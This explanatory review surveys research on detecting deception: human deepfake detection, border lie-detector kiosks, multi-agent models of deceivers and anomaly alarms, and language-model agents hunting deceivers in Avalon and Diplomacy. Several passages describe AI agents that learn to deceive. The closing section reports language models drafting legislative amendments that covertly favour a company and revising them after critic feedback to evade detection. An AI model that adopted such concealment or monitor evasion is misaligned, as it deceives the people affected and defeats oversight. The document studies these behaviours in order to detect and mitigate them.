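Nobody mistakes Greta for a real person, but deepfakes are recordings, images or text that AI generates to pass as real. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people recognise deepfakes little better than they recognise lies.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
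| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| All media | 56% | 49% to 62% |
| With training, AI support or similar help | 65% | 55% to 74% |

Only the last interval excludes 50%. A separate calculation from odds ratios gave a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which would fit a tendency to assume recordings are genuine.

Overall accuracy at detecting deepfakes is close to the 54% for lie detection, but the tasks have little in common. Someone judging a deepfake has to decide how a recording was made, not whether the speaker believes what they are saying. People can lie in genuine videos, and the statements in a synthetic video may all be true. The person whose face appears in a deepfake may never have said the words, so their expression can't reveal what they were thinking. The useful clues are technical flaws, such as a badly matched mouth, which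 may disappear with the next version of the software. The help that raised accuracy to 65% included feedback on practice attempts and caricatures that exaggerate a fake's flaws, neither of which would expose someone lying in a genuine recording.

### Characters that ask the questions

Human interviewers get tired or irritable, phrase the same question differently, and influence the person they are questioning. A virtual interviewer can ask everyone the same questions in the same voice, and in several languages.

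People also seem to treat a virtual character as someone worth deceiving. In *A perceptual and behavioral analysis of facial cues to deception* (Vieira Da Fonseca Serras Pereira, de Lange and colleagues, 2018), children played a game in which they lied to a virtual agent, either alone or with other children present. Liars smiled significantly more often than truthful children, apparently to cover the lie. Children with company were more expressive and showed more cues, and observers could more easily tell which of them were lying. This suggests that the audience affects a liar's facial expressions, but children playing a game may not behave like adults at a border.

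The best-known virtual interviewer for adults is AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time). It is a kiosk with an animated face that University of Arizona researchers developed for border checks. Derrick, one of the developers, told Security Today (2011) that it had been about 89% accurate in the laboratory. A sceptic in the same article expected it to have the same accuracy and legal problems that voice-based lie detectors had at airports in Israel and Russia.

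In *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012) tested a version of the system on 37 border guards at a workshop. Four played imposters planning to plant a bomb, and carried visas with a false date of birth. An animated officer asked seven questions, including whether the visa details were correct. A microphone recorded the guards' voices and an infrared camera tracked their eyes.

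The imposters' voice quality, a measure of how clear the voice is, dropped more during the interview than the honest guards' did. The imposters also looked at the date of birth about twice as long. Eye contact, pitch and pupil size did not help distinguish the two groups. Elkins and colleagues combined voice quality and time spent looking at the date into a simple rule that identified all four imposters and wrongly flagged two honest guards. They reported an accuracy of 94.47%.

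That figure is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on travellers. A rule that cleared everyone would have been right about 33 of the 37 guards, or 89%. Elkins and colleagues built their rule from the two most useful of eight measurements and don't describe testing it on a separate group. Catching four imposters out of four is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. If one traveller in a thousand were an imposter, and the rule caught every imposter but also flagged two in 33 honest people, only about one in sixty of the travellers it flagged would be imposters.

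The test may not have measured lying, either. The day before, the experimenters had told the imposters to check their visas and note the false date, while the honest guards' visas contained no errors. Looking longer at the date may therefore show only that someone had noticed a mistake. An honest traveller might also look longer at a clerical error in their passport.

AVATAR then moved to the border post at Nogales, Arizona, where it interviewed people applying for faster border crossings. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports 258 completed interviews. The kiosk recognized only three words ("yes", "no" and "repeat") and flagged answers in which a person's voice differed greatly from their baseline. The trials tested whether the kiosk could conduct the interviews and whether applicants and officers would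 accept it. Nunamaker and colleagues left the accuracy of its risk scores to later studies.

One argument for a personal baseline is that it protects people who are simply nervous about being interviewed, but it does so only if they are equally nervous throughout. One interview question, "Were any of the other names used for illegal purposes?", could alarm an honest applicant more than a question about an address. The comparison-question polygraph has the same weakness.

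The European border agency Frontex sponsored a further trial at Bucharest airport, described in the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013), and Canada's border agency later tested the kiosk as well. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes sensors that also covered gestures and posture, and could reportedly tell when a traveller was curling their toes. Adding sensors makes researchers more likely to find a real difference between liars and honest people, but also more likely to find a spurious one, especially in a small sample.

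The European Union funded a similar project called iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard questioned travellers by webcam before their journey while software looked for signs of deception. Its partners tested the system in 2018 in countries including Hungary and Greece. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents and sued when the responsible EU agency withheld many of them.

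In December 2021 the EU's General Court gave Patrick Breyer a partial victory. By his account, the court held that the public could see documents discussing the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but that commercial interests justified withholding information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination. He appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled in September 2023, according to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that he lost and that the project appears to have ended in 2019. The case concerned public access to documents, so the courts did not have to decide whether the lie detector worked.

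## How can an agent tell that another agent is deceiving it?

Software agents that exchange messages usually have no faces or voices to study, but they can keep a complete record of what others have told them and simulate what an honest agent would have done in their place. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, criticises cue-based detection for looking only at surface behaviour and ignoring the speaker's knowledge and situation. An agent can instead compare another's opinions with those of similar agents, work out what the other believes and wants, or check whether the other's behaviour fits any pattern it knows how to explain.

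### Comparing an adviser with its peers

If two advisers have usually agreed, and one suddenly gives an opinion that you wouldn't predict from the other's, it may be slanting its advice. Santos and Li built a detector that uses such correlations. It needs enough past opinions to estimate what each adviser would honestly say, but it doesn't need the right answer.

An adviser may also depart from the prediction because it is misinformed. In an article from Dartmouth Engineering, Santos says that deliberate deception "poses a much larger threat than unintentional mistakes", so a useful detector should tell them apart. Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, try to do this by examining how the claims in a story fit together. An honest speaker reasons from evidence to a conclusion, while a deceiver chooses the conclusion first and adjusts other claims to support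 it. Honest errors can therefore appear anywhere in a story, but a deceiver's changes should cluster around the conclusion and make it more convincing.

Li and Santos simulated a court case from a Hong Kong television drama, in which a celebrity falsely accuses a fan of drugging and raping her. They represented the celebrity's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims linked by conditional probabilities. For example, if the fan knew her address, the probability that he drove her home was 0.9. To produce the lie, they entered the rape as an established fact and recalculated the other claims. This changed nine of the 16 claims in the network.

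They also created 29 honest agents by slightly altering the accuser's network or that of a genuine victim, and ran every network 100 times on different evidence to learn whose beliefs went together. They then predicted the accuser's beliefs with GroupLens, a method originally designed for recommending online news articles. In its usual form, the prediction for agent *i* is

predicted belief = *mᵢ* + Σⱼ *rᵢⱼ*(*bⱼ* − *mⱼ*) / Σⱼ |*rᵢⱼ*|

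where *m* is an agent's average past answer, *bⱼ* is what agent *j* now believes about the claim, and *rᵢⱼ* is how strongly the two agents' answers have correlated. Agents that usually agree with the accuser pull the prediction towards their own view, and agents that usually disagree push it away.

Li and Santos treated a claim as suspicious if it differed from the prediction by at least three standard deviations more than in training. This test identified eight of the nine changed claims. The ninth, about who supplied the drugs, was just below the threshold at 2.93 standard deviations. The three claims that the accuser could have changed but didn't were all well below it.

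To distinguish the lie from a mistake, they also compared each claim with the beliefs of honest agents who had reached the same conclusion. By this standard, the claims the accuser had altered heavily were mostly convincing, and the weak points were details she had left unchanged. For example, a genuine victim would have believed that the man was a regular at the party club, where he could have obtained drugs, but the accuser kept the true detail that he was new there. In stories with random errors, the heavily altered claims were the weak points and the unchanged details were mostly convincing.

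| Measure | Deceptive story | Stories with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between departing from one's own usual views and departing from other honest agents' views | −0.52 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Suspicious claims that the conclusion and the evidence would predict | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 in a typical story |

These figures describe one fictional liar, whom Li and Santos programmed to lie in the way their theory assumes. They show that the measures can detect this kind of lie, but not that real deceivers lie this way. The accuser could also compare her with 19 honest near-copies, which few real advisers have.

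The method also relies on the past opinions being honest. If an adviser has always slanted its advice, its latest slanted opinion will look consistent with the earlier ones. The prediction will be false if several correlated advisers agree on the same false story. Santos and Li ran preliminary experiments with more than one deceiver, but comparing an adviser with its peers cannot expose a lie that all of them are telling.

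### Questioning a suspected deceiver

An agent with nobody else to consult has to question the agent it suspects. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation of such a conversation between an interrogator, Ivan, and a deceiver, Donald. Each program stores a list of what the other believes, and Donald can use its list to simulate what Ivan would conclude from a given answer.

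Suppose Donald is selling a car that has had several owners and is a bad buy. Ivan believes that a car with only one owner is a good buy, and asks whether Donald's car has had only one. Their exchange runs as follows.

1. Donald simulates a truthful answer and finds that Ivan would not conclude that the car is a good buy.
2. Donald simulates a lie and finds that Ivan would.
3. Donald estimates the lie's chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust, Donald's skill at communicating and Donald's confidence in its picture of Ivan's mind, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
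4. Donald lies if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise tells the truth. A reckless Donald needs 0.25 and a cautious one 0.75.
5. Ivan accepts the answer if its trust in Donald is high enough, and otherwise believes the opposite. A credulous Ivan needs 0.25 and a sceptical one 0.75.

In one run, Donald was cautious, Ivan was sceptical, and Ivan's trust was 0.4. Donald's skill and confidence were both 0.8, so it put the chance of success at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and told the truth. Ivan didn't trust the answer and believed the opposite, which was what Donald had wanted.

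| | Ivan trusts Donald | Ivan distrusts Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Donald lies | Ivan is deceived | Ivan avoids the false belief |
| Donald tells the truth | Ivan learns the truth | Ivan reaches the false belief unaided |

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that scepticism can do a deceiver's work for it. But the trouble comes from Ivan's rule for handling distrust. By Bayes' rule, Donald's claim that the car has had one owner should change Ivan's odds as follows:

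odds after the claim = odds before × *P*(claim if true) / *P*(claim if false)

If Donald would make the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Ivan has learned nothing. Ivan should believe the opposite only if Donald is more likely to make the claim when it is false. A seller who admits that an item has had several owners is probably telling the truth, because a dishonest seller would have little reason to say so. Ivan can't draw this conclusion because it never simulates what Donald would gain from each answer.

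In the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi accepts that a tendency to disbelieve is different from an ability to detect deception. Sarkadi compares three dialogue models, only one of which represents detection. In that model, both agents build arguments and whole stories from what they think the other knows, and the deceiver has to get the interrogator to accept the resulting story. Sarkadi had not yet implemented this model, and none of the three lets the deceiver mislead through its surroundings, for example by planting evidence.

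### Inferring a role from actions

An agent's actions reveal something about it even if it never answers a question. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, studied this in a game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. The soldiers can only move and shoot, and they see only a few tiles around them. The red soldier can see the role of anyone in view, but the blue soldiers don't know who is on their side.

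A blue soldier can update its belief about another soldier's role with Bayes' rule:

*P*(role | action, *h*) = *P*(action | role, *h*) × *P*(role) / Σᵣ *P*(action | *r*, *h*) × *P*(*r*)

Here *h* is everything the other soldier has observed so far, and the sum is over all possible roles *r*. The term *P*(action | role, *h*) is the probability that a soldier with that role would take the action after observing *h*.

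Detecting deception is difficult because the observer doesn't know *h*. Suppose a soldier shoots east, where the general is standing. If the soldier could see the general, the shot looks like an attempt to kill. If not, it may mean nothing. The observer therefore has to work out what the soldier could see in order to interpret the shot.

One of the other five soldiers is red, so a blue soldier starts with a 20% suspicion of each. Suppose a red soldier who sees the general shoots 90% of the time, while any other soldier, including a red one who can't see the general, fires in that direction 5% of the time.

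| Could the shooter see the general? | Probability that the shooter is red |
|---|---|
| Yes | 82% |
| No | 20% |
| The observer thinks it equally likely either way | 70% |

An observer who assumed that everyone sees what it sees would make confident mistakes, such as accusing a blue soldier of deliberately firing at a general the soldier didn't know was there. A deceiver who understands the observer's view can wait to act on its real aims until nobody would recognise them. Observers have less to guess in the board game Avalon, where nearly everything is public except the players' roles and the identity of saboteurs.

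Aitchison and colleagues trained some red soldiers with an extra reward for actions that would mislead a Bayesian observer about their role. Blue soldiers that trained against them assigned an average probability of 0.617 to the other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 for those that faced ordinary red soldiers. Ignoring behaviour and using only the number of players on each team would have given 0.659.

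Observing the deceivers therefore seems to have left the blue soldiers worse at guessing roles than counting would have, but the 95% margin of error on the 0.617 was 0.08, so they may have done no worse. The blue soldiers were also neural networks that learned to guess roles from experience and did not explicitly apply Bayes' rule. The experiment shows that deceivers can mislead learned observers by planning against an imagined Bayesian one, but not how well an observer that used Bayes' rule would do.

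Confusion about roles did surprisingly little damage. On a scale from −10 to 10, the red soldier's average score rose only from −8.7 to −7.2, and the blue team eventually won about as often as before. The green soldier gradually learned to hide its role, although nobody had rewarded it for deceiving. It probably did so because red soldiers were pretending to be green and blue soldiers had become hostile to anyone who looked green. An observer that treats concealment as a sign of guilt would misjudge a harmless soldier hiding for its own safety.

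### Opponents that reason one level deeper

Bayes' rule helps an observer only if the correct explanation is among those the observer considers. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies deceivers that the victim can't consider because they reason too deeply for it to model.

An agent's depth of mentalising is how many layers of "what it thinks I think" it can represent. An agent at depth −1 treats others as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others are at depth −1 and tries to infer what they want. An agent at depth 1 assumes that others are at depth 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs.

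In this scheme, an agent can't correctly model one that is a level deeper. To model a depth-1 opponent, a depth-0 agent would have to model the opponent's model of the agent, which would include the agent's model of the opponent, and so on. The agent can stop the regress by adding another layer and becoming a deeper agent itself, but a still deeper opponent can then exploit it in the same way. More evidence doesn't solve the problem, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between explanations the agent already has.

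Alon and colleagues demonstrate this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three kinds of sender: one that makes random offers, one that wants to keep more than a tenth, and one that wants to keep more than half.

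When the sender wants to keep a certain share, the receiver refuses low offers until the sender stops improving them. When the sender makes random offers, refusing achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept everything. A depth-1 sender can exploit this by opening with a fairly generous offer that a greedy sender would be unlikely to make, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Depending on the share it wanted, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

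The low offers don't expose the sender because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers. Twelve low offers in a row have a probability of (1/11)¹², the same as any other particular sequence. A person would find such a run suspicious, but the receiver compares only the three explanations it has, and randomness still looks like the best one.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

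The receiver can still notice that its best explanation is poor. Alon and colleagues used this idea to build the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is pronounced "aleph"), which adds an alarm to a standard model of planning among other agents. The alarm applies two tests to each kind of opponent the agent knows about.

The typicality test checks whether an opponent's actions are typical of that kind of opponent. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. It then compresses the real offers. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a "random" sender who keeps making the same low offer stands out. A setting called δ determines how extreme the result must be for the sender to fail the test.

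The reward test compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would have earned in simulated games against that kind of sender. A second parameter, ω, sets the acceptable range. A deceiver that wants to profit at the receiver's expense has to take more than the sender it is imitating would, so this test targets the purpose of the deception.

If an opponent fails either test for a given kind in any round, the receiver permanently rules out that kind. If it rules out every kind, it concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops acting on its beliefs about them. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every remaining offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

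This works as a threat, even though it looks self-destructive, because a sender that can predict the receiver's choices can also predict the refusal and has a reason to avoid provoking it. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more money. Under most settings, the sender that wanted to keep over half didn't try to pass the tests, because doing so would have cost it too much.

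Greater equality did not always make the receiver richer, and some settings cut its earnings by more than half. Under some settings, a receiver that cares about its own income rather than equality might prefer to be deceived. The best settings also depended on the sender.

Alon and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random and used for 12 rounds. In each round, the row player, who knows which table was chosen, picks a row, and the column player, who doesn't, picks a column. The numbers in the table are the row player's winnings, and neither player sees the payoffs until the end.

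| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player who expects its opponent to choose at random prefers the top row in Table 1 and the bottom row in Table 2. In Table 1, the top row averages 2 and the bottom row about 0.67. A depth-0 column player can therefore infer the table from the row and pick the column where it loses nothing. A depth-1 row player exploits this by choosing the bottom row in Table 1. The column player concludes that they are playing Table 2, picks the left column and loses 4. Alon and colleagues found an average gap of 7 points between the two players.

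A depth-2 column player expects this bluff. When it sees the bottom row, it works out that the real table is Table 1, chooses the right column and wins 2. The depth-1 row player can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it treats its expected losses as bad luck and keeps bluffing.

With the alarm added, the row player noticed that the column player's choices were not typical of any opponent it knew. Only the typicality test could help here, because the payoffs were hidden. The test compares how often the opponent takes each action with how often it should:

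|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

For example, if an opponent should choose a column half the time and δ is 0.2, the column's observed frequency must lie between 40% and 60%. After the alarm, the row player switched to the row whose worst outcome was least bad. In Table 1 that is the top row, where the player can't lose anything, whereas in the bottom row the player can lose 2. An honest player would also choose the top row, so the bluffing stopped. The column player then did best by choosing the middle column, and both players got 0.

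The player that the alarm protected in this test was itself a deceiver that a deeper one had fooled. The result shows that the mechanism can make bluffing unprofitable, but not how well it would have protected the original victim at depth 0.

### Unusual but honest agents

An alarm that responds to anything unexpected will sometimes go off for honest agents. In the ultimatum game, a strictly set alarm led the receiver to reject offers from genuinely random senders. The receiver lost its share of those offers without improving later ones, because a random sender doesn't change its offers to avoid punishment.

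The settings allow many such mistakes. In the algorithm as Alon and colleagues write it, a receiver with ω set to 0.3 accepts only total earnings between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A genuinely random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time in any one round, and the receiver would never reconsider.

Whether the alarm is worth having depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose 10% of senders are deceivers, and the alarm gains the receiver 2 extra units per game with each of them. Honest senders' random offers average half a unit, so a receiver that wrongly cuts one off at the start loses 6 units over 12 rounds. The receiver then comes out ahead only if it cuts off fewer than about 3.7% of honest senders, the rate at which gains and losses balance (0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.9 × 0.037 × 6). The gain of 2 units is hypothetical, but a receiver that mostly meets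 honest senders would need a far more tolerant alarm than one that mostly meets deceivers.

An honest agent can also set off the alarm if the observer's expectations were wrong from the start. The agent may have unfamiliar goals or have made a random mistake. Alon and colleagues' reward test even reacts to an opponent that is more generous than expected, though a designer could make it ignore rewards that are higher than expected. They compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia, and suggest that people might become suspicious this way without thinking too much about others' minds. They also propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that a small surprise wouldn't end all cooperation.

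Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that deceptive behaviour can emerge because agents have conflicting objectives or an incomplete picture of their situation, as well as because one of them set out to manipulate the others. A victim can't tell from behaviour alone which of these causes is responsible. The cause may not matter if the victim only wants to avoid a loss, but it does matter if the victim responds with permanent punishment.

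### Deceivers that adapt

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works. It can then run the tests itself and choose actions that just pass, as the deceptive senders did. Alon and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The alarm led the senders to imitate a random sender more carefully, and never forced them to reveal what they were.

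A deceiver that behaved exactly like an honest sender would pass every test but gain nothing from the deception. The tests therefore limit what a deceiver can take even when they fail to identify it. This protection is weaker when honest behaviour varies a lot, because a deceiver can then take more without standing out. It also depends on repeated contact, because the victim has no chance to punish a deceiver that behaves honestly for eleven rounds and cheats in the twelfth and last.

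The victim could instead learn to reason more deeply, but the deceiver could then do the same. Alon and colleagues warn of a computationally intensive arms race, citing simulations from Sarkadi's 2023 paper *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* in which deception drove agent societies to develop higher levels of theory of mind. Each extra level requires an agent to simulate another agent's simulations, so the computation grows quickly.

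The race may have diminishing returns. Aitchison and colleagues limited their agents to two levels because de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had found in earlier simulations that the first two levels helped agents beat shallower opponents, while deeper ones added little. Those results are averages, however, and the zero-sum game showed that a single extra level can be enough to exploit a particular opponent. Whether agents can keep checking on each other also depends on how many resources an investigation uses and who supplies them, which researchers study with population models.

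A victim that can model a deceiver's reasoning can still be deceived if the deceiver understands the victim's habits equally well. According to Alon and colleagues, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi assumed in *Limitations of Theory of Mind Defenses against Deception in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) that victims could use theory of mind to distinguish deceptive from honest messages, yet deceivers still thrived when they could exploit predictable play, biases in how agents learn, or irrational choices. For instance, if a victim always investigates the same kind of message, the deceiver can avoid sending that kind.

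## How well do language-model agents find deceivers in games and negotiations?

The simulated agents in the previous section exchanged offers, moves or a few fixed statements. Language-model agents can also argue, accuse and make excuses, which gives a detector more evidence but a deceiver more ways to explain it away. Researchers often test them in hidden-role games, in which a minority conceals its allegiance and the majority has to find it. The experimenter assigns the roles and so knows who the deceivers are, but this isn't enough to label each statement as true or false, because deceivers also say many true things.

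### What a failed quest reveals

In the board game Avalon, each player is secretly Good or Evil. Evil players know who their partners are, while most Good players know only their own role. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest and everyone votes on it. The team's members then secretly support or sabotage the quest. Good players always support it, and a single sabotage makes it fail. The first side to win three quests wins the game.

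Suppose an honest investigator plays with four others, A, B, C and D, two of whom are Evil. Six Evil pairs are possible, all equally likely at first. A and B go on a quest together and it fails. The investigator can then use Bayes' rule to weight each pair by the chance that it would have produced this failure.

| Evil pair | Chance of failure if Evil players always sabotage | Chance if each sabotages half the time |
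|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2.75 |

If Evil players always sabotage, the failure rules out only C and D as the Evil pair. Three of the five remaining pairs include A, so A is Evil with probability 3/5 = 0.6. Two include C, so C is Evil with probability 2/5 = 0.4. If each Evil player sabotages half the time, A is Evil with probability (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2.75, or about 0.64, and C with probability (0.5 + 0.5) / 2.75, or about 0.36.

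The choice of assumption matters much more when the quest passes. A pass proves that C and D are the Evil pair if Evil players always sabotage, but if they sabotage only half the time, C is Evil with probability of only about 0.62. An Evil player can therefore stay hidden by sometimes letting a quest pass.

### From votes to conversation

DeepRole, a program that Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner, Parkes and Tenenbaum described in 2019, played Avalon without conversation. It excluded role assignments that the quest results made impossible and weighted the rest by how players in each role would have voted and chosen teams. It learned by playing against itself and did better than human players online.

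Language models could join the discussion, but they were easily misled. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an Evil player suggested replacing a Good team member with an Evil one. A model playing a Good role wrote out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), concluded that Evil players could help the quest succeed, and accepted the suggestion.

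In the proposed remedy, recursive contemplation, the model first guesses the other players' roles and privately drafts what to say. Before speaking, it predicts how Good and Evil players would each react to the draft, and revises it. With ChatGPT and Claude as players, the Good side succeeded more often with this method than with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

It also made Evil players more successful. Imagining other points of view helped most on the Good side, while revising the draft helped most on the Evil side. Success rates measure detection only indirectly, because a side can also win through luck with its teams or by keeping its own secrets.

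### AVCORP

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *AVCORP* that later researchers added tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and collected human players' strategies and reasoning. *AVCORP* adds a collection of 5,000 utterances from 250 simplified Avalon games, meant for training detectors. Each game has two Evil players and three Good players, one of whom is the investigator.

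A program first set the roles, teams, votes and quest results, and language models then wrote the discussions. For each of the 4,000 utterances by players other than the investigator, the models followed one of 37 assigned tactics, such as sharing evidence or deflecting blame. The other 1,000 utterances are the investigator's, and each comes with a reasoning trace. The trace contains a Good and an Evil explanation of each player's behaviour, a rating of how suspicious the player is, and the player's probable beliefs. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want the investigator to believe. It ends with the names of the likely Evil players.

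By the end, the traces identified exactly the right pair in 233 of the 250 games. Quest results alone were enough to identify the pair in only 12 games, and guessing at random among the pairs those results allowed would be right in about 81 on average. Saad and colleagues credit the dialogue with most of the difference. But votes and team choices also depended on the players' roles, so they may have helped too.

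Some access to the true roles also contributed to the 93% success rate. For each round, a language model chose between two candidate traces, one of them written with recursive contemplation. When both met all the quality criteria, as they did in 79% of cases, the model could use the true roles to break the tie. In a sample of 100, two people who didn't know the roles made almost the same choices, which suggests that the better-reasoned trace was usually also the more accurate one.

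Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. A model solved a game if, at the end, it named both Evil players and nobody else. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of accusations that were correct with the share of Evil players named.

| Detector | Games solved, out of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
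| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B without training, same prompt | 12 | 0.72 |
| Naming two players at random | about 4 | 0.50 |
| Naming all four players | 0 | 0.67 |

A small model trained on one kind of game can evidently keep up with much larger models that lack that training. The ranking is less certain, because a score of 18 in only 25 games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The winning version was also the best of several, and the researchers trained it only once.

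Some of the other versions learned to accuse too freely. Under the first set of training rewards, one version named about three players per round as Evil, although it had the information that only two were. Its F1 score rose, but it solved slightly fewer games than before this stage of training. The rewards gave partial credit for lists that contained both right and wrong names, so accusing an extra player lowered the reward only slightly. Revised rewards, which checked whether the model assigned more suspicion to Evil players than to Good ones, largely fixed this.

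The gains were smaller on 20 games played by people. These games had six players and special roles, so the investigator had to find two Evil players among five. Every trained version had a higher round-by-round F1 score (0.53 to 0.60) than the untrained model (0.43 to 0.46), mainly because it named more of the Evil players.

Training did not reliably improve the final verdict. The trained version that had solved 18 of the 25 generated games solved 7 of the 20 human games, while the untrained model solved 4 or 8, depending on the prompt. Adding advice on weighing evidence and a more detailed game record to the prompt raised one untrained score from 1 game to 8, a bigger improvement than any training run achieved on the human games.

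### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no fixed teams. Seven players compete to conquer Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. Most messages are honest because players need allies. In twelve games, players labelled 842 of their own 17,289 messages, or about 5%, as lies.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the idea that a lie about a move should benefit the liar. The detector uses Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, to estimate how good a position is for each player. Suppose player *j* proposes that player *i* make the move *âᵢ* and promises to make *âⱼ* in return. Without the deal, *i* would make *aᵢ* and *j* would make *aⱼ*. Their estimated future rewards are *uᵢ* and *uⱼ*, and the detector calculates three numbers.

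| Measure | What it estimates | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | What *i* gains by accepting, if *j* keeps the promise | *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *âⱼ*) |
| Switch | What *i* loses if *j* breaks it | *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*) − *uᵢ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*) |
| Edge | What *j* gains if *i* is taken in | *uⱼ*(*âᵢ*, *aⱼ*) − *uⱼ*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) |

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, it flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, received the message, the board position and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves. It caught about 55% of the lies but flagged 455 messages. Only 9.5% of those were lies, hardly better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random.

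Llama's balanced accuracy works out at about 55%, close to that of unaided people judging strangers, and the value-based detector's at about 62%. More importantly, the value-based detector's warnings were rarely wrong, so a player could act on them. It caught few lies, however, although Wongkamjan and colleagues had set out to catch as many as possible.

On a larger collection of games, which included messages from Cicero, reviewers judged 73% of the detector's accusations correct. They checked whether the sender's moves matched the promise. This check can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind.

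The detector's errors follow from its design. Two-thirds of the lies it missed contained no proposal that the software could turn into moves. In an example from *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), France tells England that Germany has been urging France to attack. France promises no move, so comparing rewards can't show whether it is lying. A motive to lie is a reason to check a statement, but many people with a motive are honest. The one honest message that the detector flagged came from a player who could have gained by betraying an ally but kept the promise.

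Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between people and Cicero. Cicero won nearly all of them, although it was less deceptive than the human players and they could reliably tell which player it was. The researchers looked for deception by comparing promised moves with actual ones and by asking players to label lies. They acknowledge that these methods miss some deception, because some top players deceive without saying anything untrue.

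### Deception without false statements

An amendment to a law can mislead without making a false statement, by hiding whom it is meant to benefit. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), one language model drafted amendments to real US congressional bills to secretly favour a particular company. A second model, the critic, received descriptions of 4 to 12 companies and had to work out which would benefit most.

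The critics identified the right company in 43% to 83% of first drafts, depending on the model, compared with about 21% by guessing. When a critic was right, the drafter received its explanation and could try again up to twice. The critics' success rate then fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen 72B, had the highest initial rate and the largest fall, from 84% to 41%.

The exchange ended as soon as the critic chose the wrong company, so the drafter needed to succeed only once in three attempts. Some of the fall may reflect these extra attempts rather than better concealment. The later drafts were still harmful. Qwen 72B assessed its own amendments as delivering 84% of the intended benefits, compared with 96% at first. People who checked a sample largely agreed with such assessments.

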